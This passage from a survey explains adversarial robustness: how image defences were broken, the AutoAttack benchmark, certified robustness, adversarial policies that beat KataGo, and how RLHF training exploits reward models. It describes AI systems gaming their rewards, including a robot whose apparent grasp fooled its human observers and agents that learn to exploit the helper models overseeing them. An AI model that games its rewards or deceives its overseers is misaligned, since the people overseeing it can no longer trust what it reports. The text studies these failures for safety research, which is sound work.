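The *k*-winners-take-all defense was designed to mask gradients. Each layer of the network keeps its *k* largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which outputs are kept, so the network's scores jump, and the gradient at any point is useless a short distance away. Its inventors reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture. Their 100-step attack reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

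Another defence tried to detect adversarial pictures instead of classifying them correctly. It added noise to a picture and rejected the picture if the network's scores shifted suspiciously. Its inventors claimed to catch 71.4% of attacks. Ordinary attacks are easy to catch because they make the network either extremely confident in the wrong category or only slightly favour it. Tramèr and colleagues altered the picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another category. The detector caught 17% of these attacks, and none once the attack also accounted for the added noise.

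Breaking these defences required only known techniques. Their inventors had mostly tested them with an attack that had worked on some earlier defence, without asking what would defeat their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### What an automatic test can do

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, published an automatic test anyway. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum that every new defence should pass, rather than as the strongest possible attack. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures that the previous ones failed to change:

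1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and restarts from the best picture so far.
2. The same method with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong categories one after another.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradient and tries random changes, up to 5,000 per picture.

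The different loss in the second attack deals with a common form of accidental masking. Suppose a network gives the scores 12 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 4 for "deer", which makes "cat" about 98% probable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of its answers, but the probability of "cat" then rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein use

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

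where z_y is the score of the correct category, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Here it equals −(12 − 8)/(12 − 4) = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 after the multiplication, so the attacker still has a slope to follow.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, the robust accuracy they measured was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten percentage points.

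RobustBench, the leaderboard that is the source of the record figures for adversarial training, applies this test under fixed conditions. Its organisers set the datasets and perturbation budgets, and they run the attacks themselves instead of relying on results from the defences' developers. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard then shows the lower accuracy.

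To keep the results reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude networks that have zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem while classifying. They acknowledge that this biases the ranking, since such a defence could in principle be sound. AutoAttack also prints a warning when its gradient-free attack, the Square Attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other three attacks have finished. A *k*-winners-take-all network triggered this warning. Its inventors had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, which was most of the needed correction but still more than twice the 7.4% measured after 30 restarts of the Square Attack.

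The networks on the CIFAR-10 list also lost far more accuracy on deer than on most other categories, which an average does not show. Croce and colleagues state that doing well on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in deployment, where attacks may take other forms.

### A recent claim and its re-evaluation

A new defence seemed to match the results of years of research on adversarial training with a fraction of the computation. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without training on adversarial examples. Adding a little adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%, which would have been records.

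Their network receives each picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 pixels wide down to 4, each with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour. The idea comes from the human eye, which moves constantly and sees most of a scene blurred. The network also makes a separate prediction from each of many internal layers, because a perturbation that causes an error at the last layer often doesn't cause one at earlier layers. A procedure called CrossMax combines these predictions. It first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or category dominates. For each category, it then takes a high score other than the highest, such as the third highest, so one badly wrong layer can't decide the result.

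Another reason to take the claim seriously was that when Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed a picture to raise a category's score, the changes looked like that category to a person. Adversarially trained networks often have this property, but ordinary ones don't.

Jie Zhang and three colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, announced in November 2024 that they had reduced the defence's accuracy to almost zero. Their attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and a bug made each round limit the change to 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the result, and the attackers acknowledged it in December. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger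 version of the network under a correctly limited attack.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, corrected the bug and added results from a second team that included Croce and Hein. They trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 test pictures from each dataset at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
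|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging the gradient over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the perturbation, but still using it to classify the result. CrossMax had therefore been masking the gradient. Randomness had also weakened AutoAttack, which is why RobustBench doesn't accept randomised networks.

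Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the original attack could find adversarial examples that were known to exist. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the same attack. It succeeded only 60% of the time, so its failures on the original network were poor evidence of robustness.

The re-evaluation could not test the networks behind the 72% and 78% figures, which were larger or adversarially trained, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. It used 100 pictures, so its 14% accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points and is compatible with Fort's figure of over 20% for a stronger network. Both results are still far below the 48% originally claimed.

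Fort raises a different objection, that some successful attacks also change what people see. At a lecture he showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of categories. Most people agreed with the network's supposedly wrong answers, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. Two chosen pictures are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem in hundreds of CIFAR-10 photos. Zhang and colleagues found that some but not all of the changes in their own adversarial pictures had a recognisable meaning. They now save the finished pictures to disk and have a separate program check the size of the change, which would have caught an earlier bug of theirs.

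### Proving that no attack exists

Certified robustness avoids the contest between attacks and defenses by proving that no perturbation within a stated distance changes the model's answer. Randomized smoothing is the method that works best for large networks, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight robustness guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

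The defender makes many copies of the picture and adds fresh random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An ordinary network classifies every copy, and the category with the most votes wins. Now suppose an attacker moves the picture by an L2 distance r. If r is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the moved picture are mostly ones that the original could also have produced, so most of the votes must stay the same. A category that had a share p of the votes keeps at least

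Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The category still wins as long as this exceeds one half, which is true for every r smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale and the winning category gets 90% of the votes, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(0.9) is about 0.64. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance of 0.5, that category is still guaranteed at least 61% of the votes. The proof needs no assumptions about how the network works or how skilled the attacker is.

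The defender can only estimate p from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for a category, a defender who wants 99.9% confidence has to assume a true share of about 87%, and the radius shrinks to roughly 0.55. Each answer also takes 1,000 runs of the network instead of one.

The harder problem is that an L2 distance of 0.64 is tiny. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values, and a distance of 0.64 spread evenly over them would change each by less than half a brightness level. Most attacks on commercial models have a budget of 16/255 per value, and changing every value by that much gives a distance of about 24. To certify 24 with 90% of the votes, the defender would need a σ of 19. The noise would then be nineteen times as large as the difference between black and white, and no network could recognise anything in the picture.

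Most physical attacks are even further outside what a certificate covers. Turning one black pixel white is already a change of 1.7, and a sticker alters thousands of pixels. Rotating an object or dimming the light changes nearly every pixel value. Researchers have built certificates for some other kinds of change, but each covers only the kind its designers specified in advance.

A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is right. *Shadow Attack*, by Ghiasi and colleagues, exploits this. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes how it makes a change that people don't notice but that lies outside the certified distance. The classifier then gives a wrong answer with a certificate for it. The certificate is still mathematically correct, but it will mislead a user who takes it as a sign that nobody has tampered with the picture.

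A model's true robustness therefore lies between the lower bound from a certificate and the upper bound from an attack, and the gap between them is often wide. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of RobustBench because certificates usually underestimate robustness by more than a good attack overestimates it.

### Why language models are harder to test

Researchers who study adversarial images at least agree on what they are measuring. Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues argue that adversarial research on language models lacks even this agreement, because its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

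A successful attack is harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier, because a classifier's answer is right or wrong while "harmful" output has no formal definition. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output without revealing any weakness. Defending language models is also harder, because adversarial training and certificates both need a precise description of what the attacker can do. Developers mostly train on attacks they already know or add filters, and neither approach gives a calculable guarantee.

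Robustness claims for language models are hard to test. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. If a defence contains a filter similar to the judge, both will miss the same attacks, and the defence will score almost perfectly. Companies also change their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test. As with image defences, several defences for language models proved much weaker when other researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

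Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. One is that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones, which are messy. They accept much of this, but point again to the image problem, which is still unsolved.

Some argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier must use the label "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat, whereas a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Others reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless parts, so it is unclear which answers the model should never give.

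Some developers think that layers of filters and monitoring can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test a complicated, secret system. They add that in computer security, secrecy has often allowed serious flaws to survive.

The last objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Although its title denies "any progress", the paper accepts that typical attacks now fail more often and disputes only that the worst case has improved much. The improvement from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test is progress against typical attacks, which should matter to a company deciding whether to deploy an agent. But testing against a fixed set of attacks can't show what a determined attacker would achieve with a new one, and the tests of the thirteen image defences had the same problem.

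### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes resistance to adversarial examples a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires them to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack. One kind is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is almost word for word the definition of adversarial examples in OpenAI's 2017 post.

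The duty was to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed it, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

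Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or required test. It requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A manufacturer is unlikely to meet this duty by quoting a RobustBench score, because attackers of a real product need not stay within an L∞ limit. The article mostly does not apply directly to cars and civil drones, because the EU regulates them under separate vehicle and aviation laws. However, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds rules on AI to those laws.

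## What adversarial vulnerability says about unintended behaviour

The AI Act treats adversarial examples as something outsiders do to a product. In OpenAI's 2017 post, Goodfellow, Papernot and four colleagues gave a broader reason to study them. They thought the hard question in AI safety was how to get learning agents to behave as their designers intended when those agents were far more intelligent than people. Nobody had such an agent to experiment on, but researchers did have image classifiers and simple game-playing programs, which could "already behave in surprising ways that we do not intend".

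Adversarial examples can also affect agents that learn video games by trial and error. Perturbations too faint for people to see made one agent move its paddle down in Pong when it should have moved up, and made it harder for another to spot enemies in Seaquest. If designers can't get the intended behaviour from a program that plays Pong, they have some reason to doubt that they will get it from a much more capable system.

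### The argument in premises

The post makes this point in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's good behaviour on ordinary inputs does not settle how it will behave on inputs that some process has optimised to make it fail.
2. Deployed systems will meet optimised inputs.
3. So tests on ordinary inputs do not justify trusting a deployed system.

The first premise is very well established. Networks that classify more than 90% of clean photos correctly can drop to almost zero accuracy under attack. OpenAI's post explains that ordinary tests miss this because a secure model has to give good outputs for every possible input, and a test covers only a tiny, typical part of them. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random inputs will find no failures about 90% of the time. An attacker who keeps trying random inputs will need about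 10,000 attempts on average to find one, and an attacker who can compute the model's gradients will need far fewer.

The second premise is weaker. Real attackers seldom seem to compute gradients, and Gilmer and colleagues doubted that many of them need small perturbations. But a spammer who rewrites a message until it gets through is also crudely optimising an input. The developer's own training process can also do the optimising, without an attacker.

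This conclusion applies only where someone or something is searching for failures, or where a single failure would be very harmful. Ordinary tests are good enough for an app that sorts holiday photos, because nobody gains much from its mistakes and each one does little harm.

The 2017 argument can also be read in a way that doesn't need the second premise. If networks rely on non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, then a classifier can label a cat correctly because of a pattern that its designers never noticed and wouldn't have chosen. This is unintended behaviour even on ordinary photos, where nobody sees it because the labels are right. On this reading, adversarial examples matter even if nobody ever attacks the classifier, because they show that its designers don't know what it has learned.

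### Failures that nobody provokes

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), several of whom also worked at Google Brain, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a month before the study of printed photographs. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design. These failures involve no attacker, and the paper set security aside as a separate concern.

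"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example. The designer may specify the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can disable its vision, and one that earns reward only for speed can knock over a vase on the way. Or the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is meeting it, as when the robot has to guess whether a stray object belongs to someone. Or the objective may be right but the robot may learn poorly, so that a robot trained in an office does something dangerous on a factory floor.

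*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) includes both "adversaries" and "black swans", meaning rare and extreme events, under robustness. For example, a car should ignore a stop sign on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Nobody makes these signs to fool a car. The paper also cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs overreacted to unusual market conditions and to one another, and about a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes.

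*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that some ordinary photographs are also hard for a wide variety of models. The striped grilles that confused a robot's depth camera are another example of ordinary things causing errors. Programs that choose actions can also go wrong without an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues mention one that learned a boat-racing game and got a high score without finishing the race, by going the wrong way, catching fire and running into other boats.

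The frequency of a failure means something different for accidents than for attacks. If one photo in 10,000 confuses a car and nobody is choosing the photos, the car will make that mistake about once in 10,000 photos, and a large enough road test can measure the rate. But if an attacker can find and print that photo, the attacker controls how often the mistake happens. So evidence that a system is safe from accidents is not evidence that it is safe from attackers. Safety from attackers is somewhat better evidence of safety from accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that training a system for the worst an adversary can do may also prepare it for accidents, though they present this as a research direction rather than a result.

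### A superhuman program that loses to a bad player

The board game Go is a good test of whether such failures disappear once systems become good enough at their tasks, because Go programs are already far better than any person.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. Each step of that search is called a "visit", so more visits mean more computation.

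The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that its opponent would play as it did. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights or gradients. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

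The first adversary exploited the rules by leading KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

So they trained another adversary against the patched program, using just under 14% of KataGo's training computation. Its moves lead KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often changes this estimate only one move before it loses the ring. The attack also works on KataGo without the patch:

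| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. The overall decline is still clear, so more search helps, but it doesn't solve the problem.

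The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. This is the best evidence that the adversary found a particular weakness in KataGo rather than learning to play Go better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to exploit the weakness himself by studying the adversary's games, and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

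As far as Wang and colleagues know, Go players had used KataGo for about three years without finding this attack. Other people, including KataGo's main developer, David Wu, have since reproduced it, and it works on several other strong programs. Separately, Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary that beat a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program, in 65% of games at 800 visits.

Like the altered panda, these positions are inputs, found by search, on which an excellent model fails badly. They are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because nobody adds a small perturbation. The first premise therefore holds for a system that is superhuman at its task, and in a game whose point is to withstand an opponent.

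### Defending the Go programs

A human beginner who hears about the ring attack can easily learn to avoid it. In December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to train the program to avoid it too, by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. But after more training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

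In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which had received much more training by then. The second was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the program practised against the latest adversary in 18% of its games until its results stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the improved program. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a vision transformer, a design that many image models use.

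| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring, larger | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a new adversary | 512 | 81% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training the program it beat.

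The arms race is the more instructive failure. By the end, the program lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had practised on. The researchers then trained a new adversary that had seen none of the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the defended program's computation. This adversary won four games in five at 512 visits, using yet another variant of the ring. To a person, the variants differ only in details that hardly affect how to defend. The program had evidently learned each variant separately, without learning the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured.

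The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because a program that only plays against itself has little reason to explore strange positions. This is plausible but untested in Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has some evidence from a fighting game, where agents trained against varied opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one without such training. Yet a newly trained opponent still beat every one of them more than half the time, and so did people who kept a defensive posture and timed their low kicks well.

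The nine-round program was, however, harder to beat than the original when it searched deeply, and attacking it at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the computation needed at 256. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might make attacks require too much computation to be practical, but nobody has shown this for Go yet.

The Go results also bear on how to compare systems. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), two programs for a card game were almost evenly matched against each other, but their results against an opponent trained to exploit them differed by 28 percentage points. The exact gap is uncertain because the experiment had only one such training run per program, but a tournament between the two would not have revealed it at all.

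### When training plays the attacker

Researchers built the Go adversary to make KataGo lose. But ordinary training can also search for a model's mistakes unintentionally, when developers train another model to get high scores from it.

Many chatbots go through a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one.
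2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a score.
3. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights so that the average score rises.

Developers use the reward model because people can't read the enormous number of answers that the third step produces. That step has nearly the same form as a targeted attack on a classifier:

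Attack: maximise log p(y_target | x) over the input x

Training: maximise E_{y∼π_θ}[ r(y) ] over the weights θ

Here π_θ is the chatbot with weights θ, y is an answer it writes, and r(y) is the score. The attacker adjusts one input directly, while training adjusts the chatbot that writes the inputs. Both search for ways to raise the output of a fixed network, regardless of whether it rises because the answer is good or because the network is wrong.

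A small calculation shows how quickly this can go wrong. Suppose a reward model judges 9,999 answers in 10,000 sensibly, but gives the top score to one worthless answer in 10,000. The simplest way to optimise against it is to write N answers and keep the one with the highest score. The probability that at least one of the worthless answers is among them is

1 − 0.9999^N

The chance that at least one answer gets a mistaken score is 0.01% with one answer, 1% with 100, 63% with 10,000, and above 99.99% with 100,000. The chance rises only because the search covers more answers, since the reward model's accuracy stays the same. In practice, a mistaken score need not be the highest one, but the search will tend to select any answer that an error gives a very high score.

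Amodei and colleagues foresaw this in 2016. They warned that a learned reward could be open to "adversarial counterexamples", and that a system may be able to exploit it if the score is absurdly high in even one direction. Hendrycks and colleagues made the same comparison five years later and recommended testing reward models regularly for loopholes. It has also turned up in practice. FAR.AI reports that reward models for language still give high scores to some gibberish, and that developers therefore add a penalty:

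maximise E_{y∼π_θ}[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the chatbot before this stage, KL measures how far its answers have moved away from that starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This does much the same job as the perturbation budget in an attack, except that here the developer sets the limit in order to keep the search out of trouble. A tight limit keeps the chatbot near answers that the reward model judges well. It also restricts how much the chatbot can improve.

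### FAR.AI's argument and forecast

Several of the Go researchers work at FAR.AI, whose essay extends this worry to most plans for making advanced AI safe. These plans typically involve a main system that acts in the world and helper systems, such as reward models, that train or check it. If the main system can exploit its helpers, training may teach it to score well with them instead of behaving well.

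The essay rates this risk for five approaches, according to how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how much its training would push it to do so:

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
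| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification, in which a model consults copies of itself and learns from the results | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that audit a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective, as the essay says, but the reasoning is easy to follow. Imitation is fairly safe because the training goal is to match examples, so the worst ordinary failure is copying them too closely. But it stops at about human level. An audit is fairly safe as long as nobody trains on its result. But a developer who has spent a lot of money on a model probably won't discard it after a failed audit. They will adjust the training and repeat the audit, and each round selects a little more for models that pass, for whatever reason.

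FAR.AI then gives probabilities for when researchers will solve adversarial robustness: 20% before transformative AI (AI that changes the world economy on a very large scale), 45% afterwards, and 35% never. That means an 80% chance that the problem is still unsolved when such AI arrives. FAR.AI uses a fairly low standard for "solved", which requires only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Smaller losses could continue, such as those from an attacker always being able to trick an AI into giving up 10% more in a trade.

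The pessimistic part of the essay's forecast is based on ten years of intense research with modest results. The 45% depends on a large increase in funding and automated research once much of the economy relies on vulnerable systems. The precedent is cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with codemakers for a very long time and then fell behind. The American encryption standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its 2001 successor still has not been. "Never" is possible because better AI will also help attackers.

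These numbers are judgements, not the results of a model or calculation. Events since March 2023 are consistent with them but don't test them much. Three defences of Go programs failed, and the record for robust accuracy on small photos rose by about four points and then stopped rising. A quick solution therefore looks less likely, but this evidence hardly helps to decide between "later" and "never".

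### Replies to FAR.AI

The most important reply is that a reward model doesn't have to withstand every possible input. Developers can keep collecting human judgements as the chatbot changes. If it starts to produce gibberish that scores well, people will rate the gibberish poorly, and the next reward model will be trained on those ratings. The reward model then only needs to be right about the kind of answers that the current chatbot writes. On this view, poor robustness makes training more expensive, because it takes more human feedback, but doesn't make training fail. Companies have trained useful chatbots this way for years.

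This is a good reply for systems whose work people can judge. How far it extends depends on how well corrections generalise. The process takes little human effort if one correction fixes a whole family of errors, but if people have to correct nearly every error separately, they might as well score all the answers themselves. The Go arms race is discouraging here, because after nine rounds of correction the program still failed on new versions of the same mistake. The analogy isn't exact, because the new Go adversary could train for any length of time against a fixed opponent, while a developer can stop the chatbot's training at any point and update the reward model before continuing.

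Corrections also depend on people noticing the error. The essay mentions a system that learned in training to appear to grasp an object without grasping it, which fooled the people watching. Unnoticed errors will probably be the harder problem as systems take on work that people can't easily check, and a reward model that predicted human judgements perfectly wouldn't prevent them.

Another reply is that failures of this kind look like incompetence, and incompetent systems are unlikely to be very dangerous. A chatbot that has learned to write high-scoring gibberish is a bad product, and its developer will notice and fix it early. FAR.AI largely accepts the point about incompetence, but worries that a capable main system could exploit a weak overseer and learn the wrong aim because the overseer rewarded it. The main disagreement is whether training would produce such a system or just a mediocre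 one, and evidence from image classifiers and Go programs can't settle it.

The essay concedes that many adversarial errors would be tolerable. Its example is a self-driving car that gets a reward of 1 for arriving, −10 for crashing, and, because of misleading stickers on road signs, 3 for driving round the block. The car will annoy its passengers by going in circles, but its rewards still discourage crashing. A helper may therefore be good enough if it is reliable about catastrophes, even if it is unreliable about everything else.

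This is partly why FAR.AI puts more hope in safety methods that work even with weak helpers than in making the helpers robust. Developers could keep the main system from querying the tools that will audit it, or use several very different checks, so that a trick that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. Each time they improve the overseer, they could also return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it from there. The overseer would then only have to resist tricks that had already fooled it, which is easier than resisting every trick the first time. The essay reports no tests of these proposals.

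### Will more capable models be more robust?

KataGo shows that great ability at a task doesn't guarantee robustness, although ability can still help. More search made KataGo harder to beat, and FAR.AI notes that training an image classifier on a large general dataset first tends to make it more robust. KataGo is also a narrow program, and it lacks the general idea of a captured ring that human beginners have. A system with broader knowledge might have that idea.

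FAR.AI proposes comparing how fast robustness and ability improve. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between them will widen. On the standard test with small photos, the gap has narrowed. The network of 2017–18 lost 43 percentage points of accuracy under attack, and the current record-holder loses 18. But researchers built those networks specifically to resist that kind of attack, and commercial vision-language models have not improved as steadily against perturbed pictures. So far, robustness seems to come mostly from deliberate effort, with some help from general progress.

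### People have weaknesses too

People are not perfectly robust either. Perturbations can shift which category they choose, and FAR.AI cites the more serious example of cult members who have given up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives. If society can rely on people anyway, it may seem unfair to demand more of machines.

Part of the answer is that an attacker can run a copy of KataGo millions of times and keep whatever works, but can't do this to a person. Humans may have weaknesses just as bad as KataGo's that nobody has found, because experiments on people are slow and expensive and nobody can compute a gradient through a brain. People also differ, so a trick that fools one guard may not fool the next, whereas every copy of a model has the same weakness. A model and a person with the same record on ordinary cases may therefore not deserve the same trust when someone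 is trying to deceive them, though this doesn't make human judgement superior in principle.

### A robust model with the wrong aim

Completely solving adversarial examples would still leave much of the safety problem unsolved. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) draws the standard distinction between specification problems, where the system pursues something other than its designer's goal, and robustness problems, where the system behaves unsafely in an unfamiliar or disturbed situation. For example, a robot vacuum has a robustness problem if it breaks a vase because it has never encountered one. It has a specification problem if it is rewarded for each bit of dirt it collects and learns to puncture its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever.

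Amodei and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that a wrong objective can cause harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They describe adversarial counterexamples as one form of reward hacking, so resisting them can solve only part of that problem.

Adversarial vulnerability and unintended behaviour overlap when the objective is a learned network, because a lack of robustness in that network produces a wrong aim. This overlap may grow as developers use models for more of the judging. When the designer wrote down the wrong goal, robustness doesn't help and could make things slightly worse. For example, a vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt would still puncture its bag to collect more, even if no attacker could fool it, and its robustness could help it find the dirt that fell out.
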